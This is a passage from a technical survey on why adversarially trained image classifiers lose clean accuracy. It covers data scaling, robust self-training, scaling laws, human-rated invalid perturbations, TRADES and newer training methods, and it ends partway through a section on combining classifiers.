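They also measured the effect of dataset size, using networks whose outputs can't change by more than their inputs do. This restriction makes it possible to guarantee a level of accuracy under attack, here for changes to the image within a small ℓ2 budget of 36/255. With total computing held fixed, each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set raised the guaranteed accuracy by about 5 percentage points. More computing on the same images helped much less. With all 50,000 images, one of their networks reached 61.7%. At 5 points per doubling, reaching 97% would take seven more doublings, or 6.4 million images,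 and probably more, because the gains shrink at high accuracy.

### How correctly labelled examples can increase errors

A shortage of data explains low robust accuracy more directly than it explains the accuracy cost, because in Schmidt's task clean accuracy is almost perfect after one training example. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) showed in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* how a small dataset can also produce the accuracy cost. They proved that adding correctly labelled examples can make a model worse on ordinary inputs, even when a perfect model exists and the data contain no noise. Adversarial training in effect does this, since it adds altered examples with correct labels.

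Their simplest case is a model that predicts a number by multiplying each of three inputs by a weight and adding the results. Suppose the true weights are 2, 0 and 3.

1. The only training example has inputs (0, 0, 1) and output 3. Many sets of weights fit it, and the learner picks the smallest, as measured by the sum of squares: 0, 0 and 3.
2. An extra example has inputs (1, 1, 0) and the correct output, 2. The smallest weights that fit both examples are 1, 1 and 3.

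The extra example halved the error in the first weight, from 2 to 1, but it also moved the second weight from its correct value of 0 to 1. This happened because the example fixed the sum of the first two weights at 2, and the learner split that total evenly. The new error outweighs the improvement if the second input varies much more than the first. If the average square is 10 for the second input and 1 for the first, the mean squared error rises from 1 × 2² = 4 to 1 × 1² + 10 × 1² = 11.

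In general, the extra examples reduce the error by

vᵀΣv + 2wᵀΣv,

where v is the part of the true weights that they newly determine, w is the part that remains unknown, and Σ describes how much the inputs vary and how they vary together. The first term is never negative. The second can be, when learning about one direction introduces errors in another. In the example, v = (1, 1, 0) and w = (1, −1, 0), so the terms are 11 and −18, and the error rises by 7. If all inputs vary equally and independently, the second term is zero and extra examples do no harm.

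A third example, with inputs (1, 0, 0), would determine every weight and bring the error to zero. This loss of accuracy comes entirely from having too few examples, unlike the loss in Tsipras's task, which no amount of data removes.

The researchers illustrate the same effect with a curve. The true function is a staircase, and the training points lie on its steps. A smooth curve through a few of these points is nearly a straight line, which approximates the staircase well. Adding slightly shifted copies of each point at the same height forces the curve to be flat around every point. The curve then stays flat beyond the last training point while the staircase keeps rising, so it fits the overall shape worse even though the copies are all correct.

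Large neural networks are similar in that many different settings of their weights fit the training data perfectly. But the theorem covers only linear regression, so the evidence that it applies to image classifiers comes from experiments.

### Training on images without labels

The analysis suggests a remedy, which is to keep the robust model's predictions close to those of an accurate ordinary model. Robust self-training, which other researchers had proposed to improve robustness, does this with unlabelled images:

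1. Train an ordinary model on the labelled images.
2. Use it to label a large collection of unlabelled images.
3. Train a new model on both sets, using ordinary and adversarial versions of each image.

In the three-weight example, the new model must still fit both examples, so its first two weights must add up to 2. Of the weights that do, it uses those whose predictions on typical inputs are closest to the ordinary model's. The second input varies more, so changing its weight would alter the predictions more, and the first weight therefore gets most of the total. The weights are 1.82, 0.18 and 3, and the error is 0.36, compared with 4 for the ordinary model and 11 for the model trained on the extra example.

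Raghunathan and colleagues proved that, for linear regression without noise and with unlimited unlabelled data, a model trained by robust self-training never has a higher ordinary error than the model that supplied its labels. The self-trained model's error under attack is the same as its ordinary error.

Labels matter less for robustness because it depends partly on whether predictions stay consistent. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) splits the robust error into one part for ordinary accuracy and another for the stability of the prediction under small changes. Stability can be measured without labels, because a model that classifies an image as a cat and a slightly altered copy as a dog is unstable whatever the image shows.

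Raghunathan and colleagues tested robust self-training on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, using 500,000 unlabelled images from the Tiny Images collection. The last column compares each defended model with an undefended one trained on the same images.

| Training | Unlabelled images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Accuracy cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | no | 95.2% | 0.8% | – |
| Adversarial training | no | 87.3% | 45.8% | 7.9 points |
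| TRADES | no | 84.0% | 55.4% | 11.2 points |
| Standard self-training | yes | 96.4% | 0.3% | – |
| Robust self-training with adversarial training | yes | 91.8% | 58.5% | 4.6 points |
| Robust self-training with TRADES | yes | 89.7% | 63.1% | 6.7 points |

The unlabelled images reduced the accuracy cost by about two-fifths and raised robust accuracy by 8 to 13 points. Robust accuracy was measured with PGD rather than the stronger AutoAttack, so the figures are probably somewhat too high. The figures for plain adversarial training also match those published for Mądry's 2018 model, so other differences in training may account for some of the improvement in that comparison.

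With robust self-training, the loss of clean accuracy nearly disappeared at small perturbation budgets. At a budget of 2/255, a smaller network had a clean accuracy of 94.63% after standard training, 92.69% after adversarial training and 95.15% after robust self-training. At 1/255, adversarial training reached 94.15% and robust self-training 95.58%. Robust self-training beat standard training at both budgets, but it used 500,000 more images. Those images might also have raised the accuracy of an undefended small network by about 1.2 points, as they did for the larger one. Compared with that network, robust self-training would have lost roughly 0.7 points at 2/255 and 0.3 at 1/255.

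Accuracy also depends on how the unlabelled images are used in training. A method that required only consistent predictions on them, without using the ordinary model's labels, reached 56.5% robust accuracy, but its clean accuracy of 83.2% was lower than adversarial training or TRADES achieved without the extra images.

### Whether the cost grows or shrinks with more data

In the same work, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the accuracy cost on CIFAR-10 shrank as the labelled training set grew. They suggested that it might vanish with unlimited data. Tsipras and colleagues had found what looks like the opposite. In their experiments, adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few examples and reduced it when there were many. The experiments differed in several ways:

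| | Tsipras and colleagues | Raghunathan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a nine-class version of ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
| Budgets on CIFAR-10 | Usually 4/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.314 in ℓ2 | Small ℓ∞ budgets, including 1/255 and 2/255 |
| Training images | From small subsets to the full dataset | 1,250 to 50,000 |
| Images in each training step | Altered only | Half altered, half unaltered |
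| Effect of more data | A benefit turns into a cost | The cost shrinks |

The two groups disagree about smaller training sets, but their results on the full CIFAR-10 training set are close. In one experiment, Tsipras and colleagues trained on half altered and half unaltered images at a budget of 2/255, and clean accuracy fell by 2.1 points, from 92.20% to 90.13%. Raghunathan's network lost 1.9 points at the same budget.

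The choice of dataset explains part of it. Tsipras's group found that adversarial training's benefit was weaker on the other two datasets than on MNIST. A handwritten 7 is still a 7 if its pixels get slightly lighter or darker, but a network that has seen only a few digits may not have learned this. Adversarial training then works like extra training data. With thousands of digits, the network learns this without adversarial training, which then has only drawbacks.

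Theory suggests that the loss of accuracy can grow or shrink, depending on how much an attacker may change each input and on the amount of training data. In *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) studied normally distributed classes like Schmidt's. They measured the gap between the average scores that an ordinary model and a robust model give the correct class on unaltered inputs.

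A version with one feature shows what happens. The feature has a mean of 1 or −1, depending on the class, and a standard deviation of 2, and the learner may give it any weight from −1 to 1. After multiplying each example by its label and averaging, the ordinary learner gives the feature full weight, with the sign of the average. The robust learner does the same only if the average exceeds the attacker's budget. Otherwise the attack would do more harm than the feature does good, so it sets the weight to zero. With a budget of 0.9, the gap between their scores is:

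| Training examples | Gap in average score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 |
| 25 | 0.39 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 |

With one example, both learners do badly. With 25, the ordinary learner almost always gets the sign right, but the robust learner still ignores the feature about 40% of the time because noise has pushed the average below 0.9. With 1,000, the average is nearly always close enough to 1 for the robust learner to use the feature too. If the budget is above 1, however, more examples make the robust learner more likely to ignore the feature, and the gap between the two learners only grows.

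Chen and colleagues proved that, with many features, the gap shrinks to zero as the dataset grows if every feature's mean exceeds the budget. Features with means at or below the budget leave a permanent gap. The weak features in Tsipras's invented task are of this kind. On CIFAR-10, the usual budget is much smaller than the distance between images of different classes, but it may still exceed the strength of many of the faint patterns that ordinary networks use. If so, the cost could fall as the dataset grows but level off above zero.

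In *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020) used the same task to study the robust learner on its own. If the budget exceeds the mean, more data eventually lowers the learner's score on ordinary inputs. They also describe a range of budgets just below the mean where more data first helps, then hurts and then helps again. That claim is doubtful because, under the loss they define, the best robust learner gives zero weight to a feature it can't use safely, and its score then improves steadily with more data.

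This theory can't explain the benefit on MNIST, because Chen and colleagues proved that in their task the robust learner never does better than the ordinary one on unaltered inputs. It also doesn't settle what happens on CIFAR-10 with very few images, where the two groups used different networks and different mixtures of altered and unaltered images. Neither group trained on more than the 50,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images in these comparisons, so a cost that shrinks up to that point might still level off above zero.

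### What scaling laws predict

Synthetic images let researchers train on far more than 50,000 images. Bartoldson and colleagues used them to fit scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of data. They adversarially trained eight WideResNets, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images. The images came from seven generator settings that differed in image quality. In nearly all cases the networks saw each image only once, so that the formula would measure the value of new images rather than repetition. The project took 238 training runs.

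One of their formulas is

L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E,

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second as the dataset grows. E is the loss that remains when both are unlimited. For perfect synthetic images, the fitted values are A = 6.69, α = 0.24, B = 9.89, β = 0.23 and E = 0.48.

The formula accounts for image quality using FID, a standard score for generated images that is zero when their statistics match those of real ones. It multiplies E by (1 + FID)^0.16 and B by (1 + FID)^−0.28. Poor images therefore raise the loss that remains and reduce the loss that additional images can remove. The best generator had an FID of 1.65.

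To convert loss into robust accuracy, they fitted a straight line, 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L. The published constants then give these predictions for a PGD attack, which produces figures about a point higher than AutoAttack does:

| Network and data | Loss | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 316 million parameters, 100 million images, FID 1.65 | 0.73 | 71% |
| Ten times as many of both | 0.66 | 76% |
| Unlimited, FID 1.65 | 0.56 | 84% |
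| Unlimited, perfect images | 0.48 | 90% |

The second row takes 100 times as much computing as the first and gains only 5 points. Better image generators would gain more in the long run, since they raise the ceiling from 84% to 90%. The ceiling is uncertain because it lies far beyond any network trained in the study. A second formula that fitted the data well has E = 0.52, which would put the ceiling at 87%.

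The formulas led to better results than earlier work. According to the formulas, the previous record holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. With the same amount of computing, a network of 79 million parameters trained on a larger dataset was about 1 percentage point more robust. The best network, with 366 million parameters and 500 million training images (300 million of them distinct), reached 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy.

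Training that network took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that matching human accuracy on the attacked images, which they put near 90%, would take about 10³⁰ operations, even with unlimited perfect data. That is up to a billion times as many, and would take 25,000 of the leading processors of 2024 about 3,000 years. They concluded that progress would have to come from better training methods and network designs, because more computing alone is impractical.

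None of this predicts the accuracy cost. The loss in the formula is the TRADES loss, which combines errors on ordinary images with changes in the output under attack, so a lower loss could come from an improvement in either. A network that reached the ceiling of 90% robust accuracy would need at least 90% clean accuracy, but current networks already exceed that.

Among the trained networks, scaling up appears to have improved robustness more than clean accuracy. The new record holder's robust accuracy is 3.0 points higher than the previous one's, but its clean accuracy is only 0.4 points higher. To forecast how much defending a network lowers its clean accuracy, researchers would also have to train undefended networks of each size on the same synthetic images and fit a second formula to their clean accuracy.

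The laws also apply only to WideResNets on CIFAR-10, and Bartoldson and colleagues call for tests on other networks and datasets, such as vision transformers on ImageNet. The vision transformer that Wu and colleagues trained in 2025 beat the best WideResNet on both clean and robust accuracy with a sixth as many synthetic images, which suggests that network design matters.

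## Perturbations that change what the image shows

The explanations so far rely on the usual definition of robustness, under which a classifier should give every permitted version of an image the original label. That definition makes sense only if the labelled object is still visible. A change of 8/255 can make a horse look like a dog, and adversarial training then teaches the network to call that picture a horse. Some researchers therefore blame part of the loss of accuracy on the definition.

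### Attacked images that people misread

Bartoldson and colleagues looked for such images among the failures of their best CIFAR-10 network, which has 73.71% robust accuracy. AutoAttack fooled it on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, an OpenAI model that accepts images, labelled the attacked versions and rated their confidence in each label. The three people also labelled the unaltered versions.

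The researchers called an attacked image valid if two of its four raters gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. They called the other 727 images invalid. In 39% of these, most raters made the same mistake as the network, often because the attack had added what looked like features of a bird, a deer or a dog. The rest showed no clear object.

The published percentages imply these averages for the three people:

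| Attacked images that fooled the network | Number | Labelled correctly by the average person |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 1,902 | 1,574 (83%) |
| Invalid | 727 | 101 (14%) |
| All | 2,629 | 1,675 (64%) |

To estimate a ceiling for human performance, the researchers assumed that people would also be right on the 7,371 attacked images that the network classified correctly:

(7,371 + 1,675) / 10,000 = 90.46%.

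The same calculation gives 85.31% for GPT-4, which labelled 1,160 of the 2,629 images correctly. The human figure is close to the 90% limit that the team's scaling laws predict.

Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy to 7,371 / 9,273 = 79.49%, but it also raises estimated human accuracy to 96.46%, so the network is still about 17 percentage points behind. Invalid images are one reason a score of 100% is unrealistic, but they don't account for the network doing worse than people.

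### How reliable the ceiling is

The three raters were a small and unusual sample because they belonged to the research team, knew the dataset and knew that the images had been attacked. They also misread around 300 of the unaltered images, where their average accuracy was roughly 89%, about 25 points higher than on the attacked ones. Nearly a third of the 954 human errors implied by the ceiling may therefore have nothing to do with the attack.

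Nobody checked the other 7,371 images. People may misread some of them, which would lower the ceiling. Others may be invalid, in which case the network gets credit for a label people would reject. If 500 were invalid, removing them too would lower the network's accuracy from 79.49% to 78.3%. The attacks were designed to fool the network, so 90.46% doesn't measure how well people would resist attacks aimed at them.

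Other studies support the main finding that small perturbations can change what people see, especially if the attacker designs them against a robust network. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) found that small perturbations made with ordinary networks barely affected people's answers. When the perturbations were made with robust networks at an ℓ2 budget of 30, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original category. However, that budget is large enough to change every value in a 224 by 224 pixel colour image by about 20 brightness steps.

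Tsipras's invented task suggests why the attacked network matters. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) point out in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* that an attack on an ordinary classifier can work by changing weak features that people ignore. To fool a robust classifier, the attacker has to change the strong features, which people also use. Invalid images may therefore become more common as networks become more robust.

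This may also explain a disagreement about the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. Addepalli and colleagues treat it as too small to change what people see, based on example images, and expect changes of class to begin at around 16/255. Their networks were much less robust than Bartoldson's. They also found that low-contrast images change class at smaller budgets than high-contrast ones, so no single budget is right for every image.

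Two further results are weaker evidence. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, describes showing a lecture audience two images that had fooled his own defence with changes of at most 8/255. Given a short list of classes, most people picked the same ones as the model, road for a house and mountain for the sea. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, asked 330 people whether photographs of birds had been altered. Participants recognised more than 80% of the images altered by 8/255 but almost none of those altered by 1/255. However, people can notice that a photograph has been altered without seeing a different kind of bird in it.

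### Models that ignore real changes

A network trained to give the same answer under every permitted change to an image may still give that answer when a change alters what the image shows, and therefore the correct answer. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) calls these altered images invariance-based adversarial examples. They are the reverse of ordinary adversarial examples, in which the model's answer changes but the image still shows the same thing.

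The researchers made these examples from MNIST digits. For each digit, their program searched the training set for the most similar digit of another class, allowing small shifts and rotations, and moved the original towards it within the budget. They also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

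At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 of the brightness range, the program changed people's answer on 21 of 100 digits. At 0.4, it succeeded on 37, and the handmade changes succeeded 88% of the time. An undefended network's labels matched people's new labels on a third of the 21 digits, while those of a network adversarially trained at 0.3 matched on none. Networks trained at larger budgets generally matched people's labels less often.

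This problem also affects a defence with a mathematical guarantee, which had a proven robust accuracy of at least 87% on MNIST at a budget of 0.4. On the program's 100 images at that budget, the defence gave the original label 96% of the time, but its label matched people's only 63% of the time. On the handmade images, its label matched people's 12% of the time. The proof is correct under a definition of accuracy that treats the original label as right even when people no longer do.

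Choosing a better budget cannot fully solve the problem, because pixel distance is a poor measure of what a picture shows. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple using an ℓ2 change of 19, while random noise of the same size was imperceptible. A small budget leaves out many harmless changes that can fool a model, while a large one includes changes that alter the class. A distance that always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes would avoid this, but finding one is as hard as solving the classification task, because anyone who had it could classify a new image by copying the label of its nearest neighbour.

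MNIST is an extreme case because its perturbation budgets are about ten times the usual CIFAR-10 budget. The networks in the comparison still classified 99% of unaltered digits correctly, even though they no longer responded to some real changes in the digits.

### Why separated classes do not rule out invalid images

Yang and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 images of different classes are too far apart for their permitted changes to overlap. This is compatible with the finding that a permitted change can turn a horse into a dog, because the measurements compare the dataset's photographs with each other. An altered horse can look like a dog without being close to any dog in the dataset.

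An example with one measurement and invented numbers shows how both can be true. Suppose every horse in the dataset measures 0 and every dog 1, while people call anything above 0.3 a dog. If an attacker can shift a picture by up to 0.4, horses can reach 0.4 and dogs can fall to 0.6, so a classifier with a cut-off at 0.5 has 100% clean and robust accuracy. People also have 100% clean accuracy, but if half the pictures are horses, their robust accuracy is only 50%, because they call a horse shifted to 0.4 a dog. The classifier therefore scores higher on the usual test than the people whose judgement defines the classes.

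A classifier that fits all the assigned labels can therefore exist even if people reject some of those labels. Invalid images don't force it to lose clean accuracy. It would lose some clean accuracy if 4% of new photographs were dogs measuring 0.4, because it would call them horses, but the classes would then no longer be separated.

Datasets can also contain patterns that are more robust than the true difference between classes. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that the number of bright pixels helps identify an 8 in MNIST, although it is a poor guide to handwritten digits in general. A network that relies on such a pattern can do well on the test set and withstand large perturbations, yet miss a real change of digit. When the researchers shifted and rotated the training images to make such patterns less useful, the networks agreed with people more often, but those trained to withstand large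 perturbations still agreed less often than an undefended network.

Real networks might also lose clean accuracy because they learn patterns that apply to many images. A network trained to discount dog-like features in altered horses might discount them in real dogs too. Whether this happens often enough to matter is an empirical question.

### A robust error that allows the answer to change

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, describe a related problem with the model's probabilities. Suppose a picture is truly 90% likely to be a cat and 10% likely to be a dog, and a permitted change shifts the true probabilities to 70% and 30%. The usual robust error penalises a model that gives the true probabilities for the changed picture, because it requires 90% and 10% for both versions.

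Write p for the true probabilities, q for the model's, and B(x) for the permitted versions of image x. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero only when they match. The two definitions are:

| Definition | Formula |
|---|---|
| Usual robust error | E [ max over x′ in B(x) of KL( p(y given x) ‖ q(y given x′) ) ] |
| New robust error (SCORE) | E [ max over x′ in B(x) of KL( p(y given x′) ‖ q(y given x′) ) ] |

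The new definition differs only in using the true probabilities of the altered image. In the example, a model that gives the true answer of 70% and 30% has an error of at least 0.12 under the usual definition, but zero under the new one. The true probabilities also minimise the ordinary error, so the most accurate model is the most robust.

Nobody knows the true probabilities of an altered photograph, so a network can't train on the new error directly. Pang and colleagues proved that the usual error still limits it, provided that a true distance D replaces KL in both formulas:

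| usual error − C | ≤ new error ≤ usual error + C.

C is the largest change in the true probabilities within the budget, averaged over all images. Lowering the usual error helps at first. But if C is 0.12 and the usual error falls to 0.02, the new error must be at least 0.10, because the model's answers then change less than the true probabilities do. In a small simulation with C at about 0.12, the new error started to rise once the usual error had fallen to about 0.12.

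True distances worked poorly in training, so the researchers used squared error, which has a similar bound. These are their results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, measured with AutoAttack:

| Network and training | Clean, KL loss | Robust, KL loss | Clean, squared error | Robust, squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, adversarial training | 82.46% | 48.39% | 82.80% | 49.63% |
| ResNet-18, TRADES | 81.47% | 49.14% | 83.75% | 49.57% |
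| WideResNet-28-10, 1 million synthetic images | 85.97% | 60.73% | 88.61% | 61.04% |
| WideResNet-70-16, 1 million synthetic images | 86.94% | 63.58% | 89.01% | 63.35% |

The new loss may explain only part of the gains. The ResNet-18 versions with squared error also capped the loss. The large networks used a weaker TRADES penalty. With squared error, reducing that penalty from 6 to 3 raised the smaller WideResNet's clean accuracy from 86.64% to 88.60%, which accounts for most of its improvement.

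As Pang and colleagues apply it, the new definition also doesn't deal with invalid images. They assume that the most likely class never changes within the budget, which lets them keep the usual test of robust accuracy. Where that assumption fails, the two measures can disagree completely. In Tsipras's task, the Bayes classifier has zero error under the new definition because it always gives the true probabilities, yet its usual robust accuracy is below 1%. The definition removes the conflict between accuracy and robustness in this task by accepting the changed answer as correct. That is reasonable if the picture now shows something else, but it doesn't help a user who needs the original label. Pang and colleagues also acknowledge that a trade-off can remain when training data are limited.

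*Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) also attributes part of the trade-off to models whose outputs change too little under attack. It proposes a training term that encourages the output to change along with the perturbation.

### How much of the accuracy cost this could explain

The 727 invalid images directly lower robust accuracy, but such images add to the accuracy cost only if they also occur in training and the network learns something wrong from them. Three experiments roughly indicate how large that effect is.

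In *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) treat labels copied from original images to their attacked versions as a form of label noise. If an attacked image of a cat has a 10% chance of being something else, labelling all such images "cat" is like getting about 10% of the labels wrong. They replaced the copied labels with a mixture of the original label and the softened predictions of an earlier robust network. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 82.67% to 84.26% and robust accuracy from 47.35% to 49.05%. Clean accuracy also rose 1.5 points on CIFAR-100 but fell slightly on Tiny ImageNet. The new labels also largely stopped robust accuracy from falling late in training, so the improvement may come from less memorisation rather than from correcting invalid labels.

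Addepalli and colleagues relaxed the requirement that a network give the original label to images perturbed by up to 16/255. In half of the later training steps, the network could partly follow its own prediction for a more heavily altered image. In the other half, the attack had to keep the image looking similar. Together, the changes raised clean accuracy from 77.16% to 80.24% and lowered robust accuracy at 16/255 from 24.93% to 22.73%. Plain adversarial training at that budget had 64.93% clean accuracy, so other improvements in training seem to have contributed more to the gain in clean accuracy.

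Redgrave and Czajka stopped the training attack from changing the pixels that most influenced an earlier robust network. A WideResNet's clean accuracy rose from 83.85% to 86.07%, compared with 93.55% without a defence, but its robust accuracy fell from 45.52% to 36.50%. Protecting those pixels excludes many changes that leave the image's class the same, as well as changes that alter it, so the network also lost robustness that people would want.

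These results suggest that copied labels account for perhaps 1 to 3 points of the accuracy lost on CIFAR-10. Bunzel puts the total loss at 7.9 points on average for defended models with an exact baseline at 8/255. The loss at small budgets is another reason to doubt that the definition is the main cause. The ImageNet ResNet-50 trained at 1/255 lost about 4 points of clean accuracy, although people rarely notice pixel changes that small, let alone see a different object.

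Bartoldson and colleagues show that the ten-step training attack can produce invalid images, including a horse that people might take for a dog. They didn't count these images or measure their effect on clean accuracy. To test that effect directly, researchers could have people screen the attacked training images for invalid ones, then train the same network with and without them. Removing hard images might raise clean accuracy even if the images are valid, so a third network would need to omit an equal number of valid images that are just as hard to classify.

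## Training methods that reduce the cost

Changing the training method can reduce the accuracy lost to adversarial defenses, even when the network, the images and the definition of robustness stay the same. Researchers have also tried combining trained models, editing them and retraining only parts of them. Many of these methods improve clean accuracy, but some reduce robustness, and the robustness reported for others disappears under a better attack.

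### How TRADES balances two kinds of error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, introduced TRADES, which many later methods build on or compare themselves with. They started by splitting a model's robust error into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error.

Natural error is 100% minus clean accuracy. Boundary error is the share of images that the model classifies correctly but that a permitted change can push across its decision boundary. In the earlier example with 1,000 test images, the defended model's robust error of 50% consists of a natural error of 13% and a boundary error of 37%.

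Plain adversarial training lowers the loss on attacked images and doesn't separate the two parts. TRADES gives each its own term:

loss = L( f(x), y ) + β × max over x′ of L( f(x), f(x′) ).

The first term compares the model's output on the unaltered image, f(x), with the label y. The second compares f(x) with the output on the attacked version, f(x′), and β sets the weight of this difference. The attack used in training also changes, and now searches for the version whose output differs most from f(x) rather than the one with the highest loss for the label. The search has to start from a slightly shifted image because the difference and its gradient are both zero at x.

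In an invented task, each input is a number between 0 and 1, and the correct class alternates in stripes of width ε. A very small β leads to the Bayes classifier, which follows the stripes and makes no natural errors. However, an attacker can always reach the next stripe, so its robust error is 100%. A very large β leads to a classifier that gives the same answer everywhere and is wrong half the time, with or without an attack.

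Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different values of β and a perturbation budget of about 8/255, then attacked it with 20 steps of PGD.

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 4 | 82.90% | 50.25% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

As β rises, each added point of robust accuracy comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 increases robust accuracy by 18.2 points and lowers clean accuracy by 4.3. Raising it from 1 to 5 increases robust accuracy by only 6.0 points and lowers clean accuracy by 5.3. Within that range, the step from 4 to 5 adds 0.4 points of robust accuracy and loses 1.2 points of clean accuracy. On MNIST, at a budget of 0.1, raising β across its whole range lowers clean accuracy by only 0.25 points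 and raises robust accuracy from 91.09% to 95.65%.

They also compared TRADES with the CIFAR-10 model from Mądry and colleagues, which had 87.30% clean and 47.04% robust accuracy under the same kind of attack. A large network trained with TRADES at β = 1 did better on both, with 88.64% and 49.14%. At β = 6, clean accuracy fell to 84.92% and robust accuracy rose to 56.61%.

### What counts as a real improvement

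On a plot of clean accuracy against robust accuracy, the best available models form a frontier, where improving one figure means lowering the other. Changing β moves a model along the frontier, while a better method shifts the frontier so that a model can be more robust at the same clean accuracy. TRADES beat the older model on both measures at β = 1, which is evidence of such a shift. The β = 6 result alone would not be enough, because that model lost 2.4 points of clean accuracy.

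Some researchers rank methods by the average of clean and robust accuracy, which can hide this difference. In the table above, the average stays between 66.2% and 66.7% from β = 2 to β = 5, while clean accuracy varies by 3.5 points. A method with a slightly higher average may simply have a better-chosen setting. A fairer test keeps the network, the training images and the perturbation budget fixed, tries each method at several settings and compares the whole curves. (Extra or synthetic images can shift the curve too, but the credit then belongs to the data.)

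Measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy, so the test also needs an attack designed for the specific defence. A weak attack can produce results that look exactly like a shift of the frontier between accuracy and robustness.

### Smaller perturbations for images near the boundary

Several groups have tried to recover clean accuracy by treating images near the decision boundary differently. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022) argued that adversarial training creates larger margins than necessary, and they added "helper" examples to training to reduce the excess. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) list this method at 59.19% clean and 23.75% robust accuracy for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. Their own run of plain adversarial training reached 56.56% and 25.02%. The helper examples seem to gain 2.6 points of clean accuracy and lose 1.3 points of robust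 accuracy, which may only be a different balance of the same trade-off. The comparison is also inexact because the two results come from different code.

Wang and colleagues then tested how much the images near the boundary matter. They defined boundary images as those that the network classified correctly but that an attack could make it misclassify with a perturbation of 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual limit. Reducing the training perturbations for these images to 0.8/255 or zero hardly changed robust accuracy, and suitably small perturbations improved clean accuracy. Robustness fell sharply when they instead reduced the perturbations for all the other images.

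They suggest that strongly perturbed boundary images contain few patterns that carry over to new images, so the network bends its boundary around each one and gains nothing on other images. A simpler reason may also be that a network that fails on an image at 0.8/255 will often fail on it at 8/255 too, so there is little robustness to lose.

Their method, RAAT, uses small perturbations for boundary images and adds a term to the loss. For each training image, the program makes two randomly varied copies, a and b, and attacks both to get a′ and b′. The term penalises the network if its output on a blend of the attacked copies differs from the same blend of its outputs on the unattacked ones:

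f( λa′ + (1 − λ)b′ ) ≈ λf(a) + (1 − λ)f(b),

where λ is a random number between 0 and 1. If the network gives "cat" a probability of 90% on a and 70% on b, an equal blend of a′ and b′ should get 80%. For very small perturbations, Wang and colleagues proved that the term penalises only curvature in the network's response, so the output may still change steadily as the image changes. Like the redefined robust error of Pang and colleagues, this relaxes the demand for identical outputs, but here the final label must stay the same.

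These are averages over three runs, with robust accuracy under AutoAttack at the usual ℓ∞ budget:

| Network and dataset | Plain: clean | Plain: robust | RAAT: clean | RAAT: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 82.92% | 46.74% | 83.69% | 47.94% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 56.56% | 25.02% | 58.53% | 25.65% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 46.32% | 17.07% | 46.77% | 17.88% |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 87.49% | 50.96% | 87.54% | 51.76% |
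| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 59.95% | 27.27% | 59.89% | 27.81% |

RAAT slightly improves the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy compared with plain adversarial training. It produces an ordinary network with no added parts, so AutoAttack is a reasonable test. For the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the best earlier method in the comparison, which also encourages consistent outputs on varied copies of an image, came within 0.3 points of RAAT on both measures, which is about the size of the variation between runs. With the WideResNet on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose by only 0.05 points and is still about 7 points below the undefended version on RobustBench.

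A variant called RAAT++ mostly trades one kind of accuracy for the other. With the WideResNet on CIFAR-10, its clean accuracy is 4.7 points lower than RAAT's and its robust accuracy is 0.3 points higher. Adding RAAT to ReBAT, one of the strongest recent training methods, raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 82.09% to 82.76% and robust accuracy from 50.72% to 51.65%, which suggests that RAAT's benefit doesn't depend on a weak baseline.

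### Combining a standard and a robust classifier

Instead of looking for one network that does both jobs, Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, combined an accurate standard classifier with a robust one, without retraining either. The combined score for each class is

(1 − α) × standard probability + α × robust probability,

with α between 0.5 and 1.

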